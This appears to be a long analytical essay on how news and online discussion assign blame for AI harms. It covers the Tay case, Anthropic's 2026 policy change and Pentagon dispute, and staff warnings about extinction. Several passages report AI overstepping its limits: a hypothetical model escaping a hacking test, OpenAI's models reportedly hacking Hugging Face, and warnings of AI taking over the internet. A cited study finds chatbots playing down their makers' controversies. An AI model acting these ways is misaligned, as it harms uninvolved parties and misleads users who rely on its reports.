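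Human extinction gets less news coverage than the arguments about it might suggest. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), an earlier preprint that drew on news from 27 countries, found existential risks in 7.24% of 16,312 articles about harm and societal risks in 50.6%. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-wing ones (9.1% to 6.8%). The model's labels were much less accurate in this study, with a score of 0.60, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a seven-to-one gap. Ryazanov and colleagues also found that only about 1.9% of articles mentioned artificial general intelligence, both before and after ChatGPT.

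In Swedish opinion pieces about AI, the harms discussed can depend on who is writing. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15, politicians 14, and people from campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations 10. Authors from industry and academia co-wrote the remaining four.

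Near-term risks were central to 31 of the pieces, and long-term or existential risks to 11. No politician, NGO author or academic computer scientist argued about long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of the pieces that did. Nine of the 14 pieces by politicians made no argument about risk at all. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics, not politicians, were leading the debate. This differs from the British picture, but opinion pages take articles from outside contributors, so it doesn't show that Swedish news reporters relied less on companies. The sample of 74 pieces is also small enough for one prolific professor to affect the totals.

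There are still few content analyses of coverage from 2026. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), an October preprint that compares regions of the world, finds that North American news emphasizes stories of caution more than stories of innovation or collaboration. British newspapers in 2018, by contrast, were full of product launches, though the two studies used different methods and covered different countries. A journalist can also write a cautionary story about AI without blaming anyone or saying what the company that sells it should do.

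### Who or what did it

Sentences about AI can name the machine as the actor, where a sentence about an accident would normally name a person. Johnson and Verdicchio have argued against this way of talking. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises their argument that an AI system includes people as well as software, and that people debating risk can mistake the machine's autonomy for the human autonomy that drives technological harm.

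The confusion arises because "autonomous" has two meanings. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it works without a person directing each step. A person is autonomous when she can act for her own reasons, which is why others can ask her to justify what she did. A robot lawnmower is autonomous only in the first sense. If it cuts down a neighbour's tulips, the neighbour will complain to whoever set its boundary rather than blame the mower. People can more easily confuse the two meanings when they talk about a chatbot, because it can apologise.

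One objection is that the people behind a learning system may not be able to predict what it will do. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it is wrong to hold operators responsible for machine behaviour they can't foresee, and he called the result a responsibility gap. His argument is partly persuasive when a harm really was unforeseeable. But a developer usually knows in advance that its system is unpredictable, and it still decides whether to release the system, what to connect it to and how closely to watch it. People can hold the developer responsible for those decisions even if it didn't plan the outcome.

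News about safety tests raises the problem in a sharp form. Suppose a company is testing how well a new model can hack, and the model gets out of the test environment and breaks into the computers of a business that had no part in the test. Nobody at the company told it to do this. An editor could choose any of these invented headlines:

| Headline | What a reader may conclude about blame |
|---|---|
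| Rogue AI escapes test and hacks business | The model is the culprit, and the company may even look like one of its victims. |
| Company's AI hacks business during test | The model did it, but the company answers for it, as an owner does for a dog. |
| Company fails to contain AI in hacking test | The company was careless, and better safeguards would have prevented the attack. |
| Company hacks business in AI test | The company meant to do it. |
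| Business hacked during AI test | Nobody in particular is to blame, and perhaps the business had poor security. |

The fourth headline would be unfair to the company because it suggests an intention that nobody had. The first is closer to what happened, and readers ought to know that models can do things their makers never asked for. But that headline leaves out everyone who could have prevented the attack. The third names those people, but a journalist writing on the first day may not yet know whether the safeguards failed through carelessness or bad luck. In that case the second is reasonable, as long as the journalist goes on to ask in the article who set up the test.

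Short names for an event can have a similar effect. In its headline about California's lawsuit against OpenAI, CBS News called the attack by OpenAI's models the "Hugging Face hack", after the victim. The headline named OpenAI as the company being sued, but the label will probably outlast the lawsuit, and someone who reads it in five years could easily think Hugging Face did the hacking.

Ryazanov and colleagues also counted sentences that present AI as a thinker or speaker. The share of such sentences fell from 3.22% to 2.33% after ChatGPT's launch, partly because a fashion for stories about image generators had faded. Those stories, such as ones on "what AI thinks" a celebrity will look like at 70, had supplied more than a fifth of the earlier sentences. But AI news grew so much that the number of sentences presenting AI this way rose from 190 to 1,011, so an ordinary reader would have seen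 them more often.

These counts are only loosely related to blame. "AI said" may be the shortest way to report a chatbot's answer, and a sentence in which AI attacks a computer would count only if it also described the AI as thinking or speaking. The two annotators, one trained in computer science and the other in social science, agreed on only about 60 to 65% of the sentences, which suggests that even specialists struggle to decide when such language treats a machine as a person.

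### The case of Microsoft's Tay

Tay, which Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016, is the best-studied case of how news coverage assigns blame for a chatbot's behavior. Tay imitated a young American woman and learned from the messages it received, and Microsoft told users it would get smarter the more they chatted with it. Hundreds of them sent it racist and misogynistic comments. Within about a day Tay was producing hate speech, and Microsoft withdrew it, calling the incident a malicious attack. A second version soon behaved even worse, and Microsoft withdrew Tay for good.

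*Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) analysed how news stories from April to November 2016 explained Tay's failure. Journalists blamed the machine-learning code or the exchanges between Tay and the public, and named Twitter users as responsible more than twice as often as they named Microsoft. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues found the coverage simplistic and uncritical, and argued that it tended to favour business interests.

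The journalists were partly right to blame the users, who had set out to make Tay say vile things. But Microsoft chose to let strangers teach its chatbot in public and should have expected some of them to be malicious. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues separate responsibility from accountability, which is the duty to explain and justify what happened. They argue that everyone who took part in corrupting Tay shares the responsibility, but only Microsoft is accountable, and must both answer for the failure and take on obligations for the future.

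This distinction is also useful for safety promises. A company can truthfully say that a criminal misused its model and still owe the public an explanation of why its safeguards didn't stop him. However, Tay is only one case, from a time when few journalists had written about chatbots. Journalists now have much more experience with them and may be less quick to accept a company's explanation.

### Who has to act

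*Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility* (Brantner and Saurwein, 2021) gives the fullest count of who blames whom. Brantner and Saurwein drew a random sample from 45,034 Austrian news items from 1991 to 2018 that mentioned AI, robots, algorithms or automation. They coded 1,176 articles in which one of these was a real topic. For each claim about responsibility, they recorded who made it and whom it was aimed at.

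Journalists mentioned a risk in 39.2% of the articles but included claims about who should deal with risks in only 13.7%. More than two-thirds of the articles that mentioned a risk contained no such claim. These claims became more common over time, and by 2018 they appeared in one article in four.

Brantner and Saurwein found 296 claims in all:

| Group | Share of claims it made | Share of claims aimed at it |
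|---|---|---|
| Industry | 32.4% | 44.6% |
| Science and education | 30.7% | 7.4% |
| Journalists and media | 21.3% | 2.0% |
| Civil society, or society at large | 8.8% | 14.5% |
| Politicians | 5.4% | 23.3% |
| Individuals | 1.4% | 6.8% |
| Courts | 0% | 1.4% |

In the Austrian press, industry received far more claims about responsibility than anyone else, but people from industry made half of them, so the total is weak evidence that the press was holding companies to account. Of the 132 claims, 37 were by people from industry about their own responsibility and 29 were by people from industry about the responsibility of others in industry. Brantner and Saurwein counted calls to solve a problem as well as accusations of having caused one, so a carmaker that promised to make its self-driving cars safer would count as taking responsibility. A voluntary commitment would count in the same way,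 whether or not the company kept it.

By contrast, the coverage often called on politicians to act but seldom included their views. More claims were directed at society at large than at scientists and educators, and some of these were very general. One history professor wanted society to think about how robots and AI could live alongside people humanely, a broad aim that assigns no one a specific task.

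Claims about responsibility appeared in 35.1% of the articles on algorithms, 18.1% of those on AI and 7.1% of those on robots. Journalists at the time were paying a lot of attention to the power and bias of algorithms, often those of social media companies with famous owners, which may account for much of the gap. Coverage of robots was mostly cheerful.

More recent news offers several competing accounts of what should happen. *Method, Mind, and Morality* lists four narratives that Gilardi and colleagues proposed after examining the amount and tone of AI coverage: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate societal risks and balanced risks. Each gives a different idea of who has to act:

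- **Existential risk:** if AI could end human civilisation, governments and developers have to stop or slow the most dangerous work.
- **Effective accelerationism:** if faster progress is the best way to help people, regulators have to get out of the way.
- **Immediate societal risks:** if the main harms are present ones such as discrimination, the companies that sell and use AI have to change what they are doing now.
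- **Balanced risks:** if present and future dangers both matter, governments and companies have to divide their attention between them.

The same broken promise can look very different in different narratives about AI. Suppose a company drops a pledge to pause development when its models become dangerous. In a story about existential risk, this is an alarming betrayal. An accelerationist would call it common sense, and someone worried about biased hiring software may think the pledge was a distraction from the start. A journalist who adopts one of these narratives has therefore largely decided whether the company did anything wrong.

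Some journalists see critical gaps in how their industry explains AI, investigates it and holds those with power over it to account, according to *The AI stories we tell* (2026), *Journalism.co.uk*'s report on a Reuters Institute event in March 2026. This is a panel's view, not a measurement, but the Austrian figures suggest that one of the gaps is old.

### Whether the wording changes readers' minds

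Content analysis can't show how readers interpreted what journalists wrote. There is decent evidence that coverage affects which issues people consider important. Bruinsma and colleagues cite work by Shehata and Strömbäck, who found that Swedes came to see issues as more important when the traditional news media covered them more. In the classic research on this effect, McCombs and Shaw credited the press with much less influence over what people conclude about an issue. On that view, newspapers could make people worry about AI without persuading them that any particular company was at fault.

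Experiments on blame for AI's mistakes give mixed results. Bigman and colleagues (2022) found that people feel less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a human does. That would support Johnson and Verdicchio's worry, because a company might escape some anger if the public blames its software. Awad and colleagues (2018) found that when a human and an AI working together both make an error, people blame the AI less than the human. According to Westcott and Lagnado (2019), people put more blame on someone who acts on an AI's advice than on someone who acts on another person's.

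Hidalgo and colleagues (2021), however, found that people are more likely to shift responsibility to a higher authority when an AI makes a mistake. If readers do the same with the news, a headline about a rogue model might not protect the company from blame, since many would ask who was in charge of the model.

These experiments compared humans with machines, or one kind of adviser with another, but did not vary how a journalist described a single event. Inie and colleagues (2024) came closer by studying how people respond to descriptions that make technology sound human. Ryazanov and colleagues report that such language did not necessarily increase trust in the technology, but trusting a product is different from blaming its maker after an accident.

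No published experiment seems to have tested whether the wording of a news report changes how much readers blame an AI company. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving people the same article under different headlines, like those in the table above, and asking how much they blame the model, the company, the staff who ran the test and the government. Some participants should see only the headline, because many people read no further. Others should read an article that explains who set up the test, to show whether a fuller account can correct the impression left by a misleading headline.

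Even a clear result from an experiment using a single headline would be hard to apply to readers in 2026, who have seen similar wording many times. One headline may have little influence, but a small effect could build up with repetition. It could also fade if people tire of stories about escaping machines and start to ask who keeps letting them escape.

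## How people argue online about kept and broken promises

In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic broke one promise and kept another, and people argued online about both. On Tuesday it dropped a pledge to stop developing models that it couldn't make safe. By Friday it was losing its business with the US government because it had refused to drop two limits on military use. Most of the evidence about how people reacted comes from posts and app downloads, which are easy to misread.

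### What posts can show

A few prolific writers can make a protest look bigger than it is. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, which users adopted to protest when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for more than a year. The posts drew 58 million views but came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten posts each. People who preferred the new model, or never noticed the change, had no reason to use the hashtag.

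Platforms also affect which posts people see. Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, move posts up the page when users vote for them, and X favours posts it predicts will get responses. If 950 readers are indifferent to a change in a company's safety policy and 50 are furious, the 50 will write nearly all the posts, and the angriest posts may well reach the most people.

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, gathered 849,603 posts about AI companies and their chatbots from 20 Reddit communities. They had to leave out more than a fifth because the posts had been removed or deleted. They also warn that Reddit users are probably more technical than most chatbot users, and that AI may have written some of the posts.

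AI-written posts are a particular problem here because chatbots are not neutral about their makers. *Corporate Loyalty*, a pre-registered study from 2026, found strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI play down their own companies' controversies compared with other companies'. In one example, a chatbot read about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and advised the user not to change anything significant about their relationship with Anthropic. Someone who asks Claude to summarise a row about Anthropic, then posts the summary, could make the company look better without meaning to.

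Posts are still good evidence of which arguments people use, and of how the mood in one community changes over time.

### Complaints about the product come first

Reddit users mostly judge AI by whether it works. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) covers 230,576 posts from 39 communities, written between November 2022 and June 2025. Crowdworkers labelled a sample, and the researchers used GPT-5.1 to label the rest. About 31% of the posts expressed trust in generative AI and 26% expressed distrust. Nearly all the others expressed neither.

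About 95% of the trusting posts mentioned competence, but only about 11% mentioned integrity, defined as keeping to ethical principles that users accept. Among the distrustful posts, about 88% mentioned unreliability and 28% mentioned a failure to keep to such principles. People therefore raised ethics more than twice as often when explaining distrust of AI as when explaining trust, and they also cited the companies behind it more often.

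The figures for integrity are shaky, however. Of the 580 sample posts in which at least one crowdworker saw integrity, a majority agreed on only 58, and the software was also poor at detecting it. The broad finding that people talk more about performance than ethics is more reliable than any exact percentage.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues measured feelings about particular companies' models in Reddit posts between October 2022 and December 2025. The negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27% to 46%. From late 2023 to late 2025, the negative share of posts about Anthropic's models fell from 49% to 27%, and the positive share rose from roughly 20% to 35%. Both trends were under way well before the events of February 2026.

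Many of the biggest changes came around product releases. The share of negative posts about Anthropic fell by 10.5 percentage points around the release of Claude 4, which came with wide access to the coding tool Claude Code. The share of negative posts about OpenAI rose by 10.3 points around the release of GPT-5. The timing doesn't prove that the releases caused these changes, but Rahimzadeh and colleagues read samples of the posts and found people praising Claude Code and complaining about the loss of GPT-4o.

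Some of the complaints were about broken promises, but more ordinary ones than a pledge to pause. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it demonstrated voice and video features that most users couldn't yet try. The share of posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest change in the study. Users also judged xAI's Grok 3 against the company's talk of a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. Users could check promises like these by opening the app, but very few can check whether a company has followed its safety framework.

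An argument about a product can also turn into one about the company's conduct. OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 posts from nine days around the first removal. According to Rahimzadeh and colleagues, the study traced the anger to people's reliance on the model as a tool and their attachment to it as a companion.

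Wu's collection runs to the end of March 2026, so it also covers the final retirement. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify. The largest theme, at 15.3%, was how OpenAI had responded to users and whether they could trust it, followed by personal experiences with the model at 14.9%. Only 2.3% of the posts were mainly about alternatives, so people who were very angry with OpenAI were not necessarily planning to leave. Nearly 23% of the posts fitted no theme, which makes the order of the top two uncertain.

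### Whom AI professionals hold responsible

*Method, Mind, and Morality* combines a much larger body of text with interviews. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans collected 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024, and 1,391,195 tweets by verified accounts from January 2018 to April 2023. Their software found clusters of words that people use in similar contexts. Newspapers gave relatively more attention to the components of AI, such as smart home devices, and the tweets to social issues, such as European law.

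The researchers used early versions of these clusters to prompt discussion in 57 interviews with AI professionals. They held 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and spoke to 13 people both times. From the texts and interviews they identified three debates:

- **Method:** should developers build expert knowledge into AI, or let abilities emerge from more data and computing power?
- **Mind:** is an AI system a tool, or something more like a coworker?
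- **Morality:** should people slow AI development down or speed it up?

Arguments over a pledge to pause belong mainly to the third debate. Participants who engaged with moral questions tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, rarely both. Others said ethics was outside their job or they had already dealt with it.

They found responsibility especially hard to assign, and most often blamed the data. Simon, who sold customer service software, said people were building "bits on bits on bits on bits", so nobody was fully accountable. Edward thought the technology was neutral and that whoever applied it was responsible. Some developers accepted more responsibility themselves. Manish said that he and his peers couldn't close their eyes and say "data in, data out".

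Manish had the better argument, since someone at the company chose the data and decided to sell the result. But even participants who accepted that AI involved difficult trade-offs consistently said that other people should make those trade-offs. Paul had served on an international organisation's AI ethics committee that broke up without agreeing on any standard. He said some members were frustrated that they couldn't make the AI itself a moral agent.

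Davood was more optimistic because he expected companies to lose users if their AI was not ethically trustworthy. "Nobody's going to basically use it," he said.

The study can't show whether Davood was right. Its tweets end five months before Anthropic published its first safety framework, and its participants were LinkedIn users who had agreed to talk about AI, so they don't represent the industry or the public. The events of February 2026 were a better test of his claim.

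### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The first version, from September 2023, used if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), which relays a report in TIME, describes the central promise as never to train or release a model unless Anthropic could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute took the promise to mean that if Anthropic believed it could no longer control its models, "they would stop building them".

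Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. These are the main changes:

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Anthropic must meet each level's requirements itself. | Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. |
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic will pause. | There is no unconditional promise to pause. |
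| Future plans | The policy leaves the highest safety levels largely undefined. | A published roadmap sets goals that are not "hard commitments". |
| Reporting | Anthropic published a trial version of a risk report in May 2025. | Anthropic will publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its tests were inconclusive. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Second, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cited, security against the most capable state hackers was "currently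 not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the upper levels loosely enough to pass them easily, but said this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy. According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026), Anthropic also argues in the new text that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe".

In the Substack post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic no longer promised to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first. He asked why any other company should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't. This is a serious objection because Anthropic had hoped to start a "race to the top", and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one. If other companies do follow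 Anthropic's lead, they may also loosen their rules when it does.

The research organisation GovAI was more divided. Its initial reaction was "rather negative", but its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Anthropic also promised to match competitors' more effective safeguards if it could introduce them at a similar cost. The news also reached some people who don't normally read safety policies. PC Gamer found it unsurprising given the state of the industry, but still unnerving.

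Defenders of the change said that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, including when other developers didn't accept similar limits. That weakens the charge that it broke its word, but many people had understood the pledge as a firm restraint. Even when a company's written policy allows for changes, people may be surprised by one if its publicity made the commitment sound permanent.

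### The limits that Anthropic kept

Anthropic already worked with the US military but barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Their dispute was public by 13 February, when Axios reported on a feud over the military's use of Claude in a raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (cited in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, 2026).

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes an ultimatum from the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, who demanded that Anthropic allow its AI to be used for "all lawful purposes". If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, which would end its federal contracts and bar companies that worked with the government from working with Anthropic.

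Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. President Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" and ordered every federal agency to phase out its technology within six months. Hegseth then announced the label. Hours later, on Friday 27 February, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced his own agreement with the Pentagon (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*).

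The label normally applies to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic was the first American company to receive it, according to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic in early March. By 9 March the company had sued, calling the action retaliatory and unlawful. The legal fight was still going on in mid-April, according to a VentureBeat report cited in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

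Anthropic drew praise from some unexpected people. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute applauded it for standing up to the government to defend what it considered its ethics and its business choices. Toby Shapshak, a columnist for South Africa's Business Day, called the two limits "totally necessary guardrails".

The limits were narrower than some of this praise suggests. Shapshak quotes Amodei as saying that today's AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. If the systems become reliable enough, Anthropic could lift its limit on such weapons without contradicting him. Amodei also supported lawful foreign intelligence work and called partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defence of democracy".

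The best argument for the Pentagon is that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide which lawful weapons and intelligence methods a country uses. Anthropic's supporters can reply that a supplier is free to turn down work, and that the government went much further than finding another supplier. But a democracy shouldn't have to rely on a company's conscience to prevent mass surveillance. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* raises a similar concern about Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The more thorough it is, the more it seems to settle questions the public should still be debating.

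Altman claimed to have secured the same core protections that Anthropic wanted. According to Computing's *Claude tops App Store as Pentagon deal reshapes AI rivalry*, he said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. The second protection may be weaker than Anthropic's limit, because an officer could be responsible for a weapon that chooses and attacks targets on its own. Altman also said that OpenAI would decide what system to build and would include safeguards to keep the military within the agreed limits. How much protection that gives depends on the contract's exact wording and on whether OpenAI can see how the military uses its models.

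### What users did

Users spread the message "Cancel ChatGPT" on Reddit and X, and some posted guides to deleting an account and moving to Claude. Others accused Altman of opportunism because he had supported Anthropic's position before signing his own deal. An Instagram account called QuitGPT promoted the boycott, according to The Daily Upside's *Users Ghost ChatGPT for Claude as OpenAI Strikes Deal with Pentagon*.

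These posts show that some people wanted a boycott. Data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower are better evidence of how many people acted. The figures below come from Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) and, for the reviews, The Philadelphia Inquirer:

| Measure | Change from the previous day | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls in the US, 28 February | Up 295% | How many people left, and whether they came back |
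| ChatGPT downloads in the US, 28 February | Down 13% | Whether people avoided ChatGPT or only delayed |
| ChatGPT downloads in the US, 1 March | Down another 5% | How long the fall lasted |
| Claude downloads in the US, 27 February | Up 37% | Whether new users approved or were curious |
| Claude downloads in the US, 28 February | Up 51% | How many people kept using it |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store, 28 February | Up 775% | Whether the reviewers had stopped using it |

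The 295% figure is the rise in uninstalls from Friday to Saturday, so if 1,000 people had uninstalled ChatGPT on Friday, about 3,950 would have done so on Saturday. This is a large jump, but without the starting number nobody can tell what share of users left. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) compared the figure with an "average daily churn of 9 per cent". If ChatGPT lost 9% of its users every day, about half would be gone within a week. Tech Newsday more plausibly describes 9% as a typical day-over-day figure.

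Claude became the most popular iPhone app on Saturday 28 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it ranked 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl adverts, which mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT, and had stayed in the top ten since. The Pentagon dispute may therefore explain Claude's move from the top ten to first place, but not most of its rise. On Google's app store, Claude was still fifth on Monday, behind ChatGPT in second.

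Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that Claude's free active users had grown by over 60% since the start of the year and its daily sign-ups had quadrupled. Both figures include weeks before the dispute. Some people may have left ChatGPT for other reasons. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o only two weeks before the boycott, and Wu found that protest posts peaked around that time and stayed high for a while.

None of these figures covers paid subscriptions. Someone can delete the app and keep using ChatGPT in a browser, or stop paying without deleting anything. The campaign's own total is even less reliable. WrittenlyHub's *1.5 Million Users Are Quitting ChatGPT* says that QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million people had "taken action". That could include people who only shared a post, so the headline overstates the claim.

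WrittenlyHub also says that more than 600 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. That is far fewer people than use ChatGPT, but publicly criticising an employer is riskier than deleting an app.

*Pathways to AGI* treats the rush to Claude as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its commercial interests may be more compatible than critics had assumed. The download figures give that idea some support and suggest that Davood was partly right about the market, but they cover a few days when Anthropic was getting an enormous amount of free publicity. And if users had been punishing broken safety promises in general, Claude's ranking should have fallen after 24 February, but it rose to first place four days later.

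The two promises differed in more than whether Anthropic kept them. The Pentagon story involved a powerful opponent, lethal weapons and a rival that took the contract the same day. The change to the RSP was a technical revision with no obvious victim. Users could also respond to the Pentagon story by switching apps, while those who wanted a company with a firm pledge to pause had few alternatives.

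### The arguments that keep coming back

People accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of hypocrisy. Sam Altman backed Anthropic's stand, and then OpenAI took Anthropic's place. Anthropic presented itself as the careful company but dropped its strictest promise before its models reached the levels at which it would have been hardest to keep.

Anthropic can answer that it announced the change openly, with its reasons, before it needed the extra freedom. People should be able to abandon a plan that isn't working without being called hypocrites. Hypocrisy is also weak evidence about whether a rule is good, since a doctor who smokes is still right that cigarettes are harmful. The charge of hypocrisy is more convincing when it concerns reputation, because for more than two years Anthropic benefited from the belief that its commitment was binding, even though it had kept the power to change it.

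Anthropic defended itself by citing competitive pressure and the risk of handing the lead to a less careful rival. AI Coachella Valley reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given what competitors were doing. Yet in the same week, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and a competitor replaced it within hours, so competition evidently didn't stop it from keeping some costly promises.

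I think competition explains why Anthropic found the pledge to pause harder to keep, but it doesn't show that dropping the pledge was right. The Pentagon deal was worth up to $200 million, and a company can lose a contract of that size and still build leading models. If it paused development for a long time, it might lose its place among the leaders. But Anthropic risked far more than the contract, because the supply-chain label could also have driven away business customers.

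Cynics see both decisions as marketing. They say that Anthropic made its pledge to look responsible and defied the Pentagon to attract customers, and that the download figures show the second plan worked. People who follow the industry are quick to suspect marketing. One AI professional told Anthis and colleagues that the idea of AI as a coworker was "more a marketing ploy" than a reasonable claim.

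Anthropic benefited from the refusal, but it couldn't have known that in advance. It faced losing all its federal business and being given a label that no American company had received before, which would have been a reckless risk to take for publicity. A company can also have both good and selfish motives for the same decision. Outsiders can't see those motives, but they can check whether Anthropic still enforces the two limits when fewer people are watching.

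The last argument is about the lesser evil. OpenAI's defenders can say that the Pentagon was going to buy AI from someone, so it was better to buy from a company that asked for safeguards. Anthropic uses similar reasoning when it keeps building powerful models because less careful companies would build them anyway. The argument is sometimes right, but it depends on a guess about what would otherwise have happened. If OpenAI had also refused, the Pentagon might have had to negotiate. By stepping in so quickly, OpenAI made Anthropic's refusal much less of a problem for the government.

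Users who moved to Claude made a lesser-evil choice too, although some may not have realised it. Those who left ChatGPT to avoid supporting a military supplier had moved to another one. Anthropic had never refused military work in general, and CNBC reported on 5 March that the US military was using Claude in Iran.

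## How the public reads companies' warnings about their own products

Leaders and senior staff at several AI companies have said that their products could kill everyone, and the companies are still building more powerful versions. Most people would expect a company that believed this to stop. The companies usually explain that a less careful rival would build the technology anyway.

Some people think the warnings are sincere. Others think they are marketing, or a bid for rules that would suit the company. Still others think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. These views can overlap, since a warning may be correct and sincere and still benefit the company that issues it.

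### From the staff letter to Anthropic's flotation

In late July 2026, the week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace that research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

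The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea. Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years researching model training at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026) reported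 in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Both men said that current models could not cause extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

Days later Amodei published an essay calling on companies and countries to cooperate in pacing frontier AI development, with more outside observers. He also warned that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months (Franzen, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, 2026). Altman agreed with the call for pacing, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that the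 industry as a whole didn't need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed the White House accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so three weeks after Coxon's posts the companies had accepted no new legal limit.

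In November some of the people most worried about AI, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a "MisAnthropic Statement". It accused Anthropic of exploiting its reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, which describes the statement, is hostile to both Anthropic and these critics.

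Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the day after the statement. The New Republic's *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?* reports that they rose by more than 34% before falling back, and that Anthropic was among the 15 most valuable companies in the world that day. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) puts the gain at 17%.

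### First reactions

Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Department of War dismissed the idea that AI was slipping out of human control. Franzen, a technology journalist who says he consistently votes Democrat, agreed with Trump about the risk of extinction. He worries more about people using AI to hurt each other, and argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. That argument is doubtful, since many intelligent people have placed little value on other people's lives.

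Some of Coxon's readers were unimpressed for a different reason. The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’* quotes a user who complained that Coxon had quit publicly but offered "zero solutions". The complaint was a little unfair, because Coxon went on to suggest a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Another user wrote, "We are building the bomb again only this time, it thinks." The newspaper picked three replies to a post with more than 125 million views, so they can't show how most readers took it.

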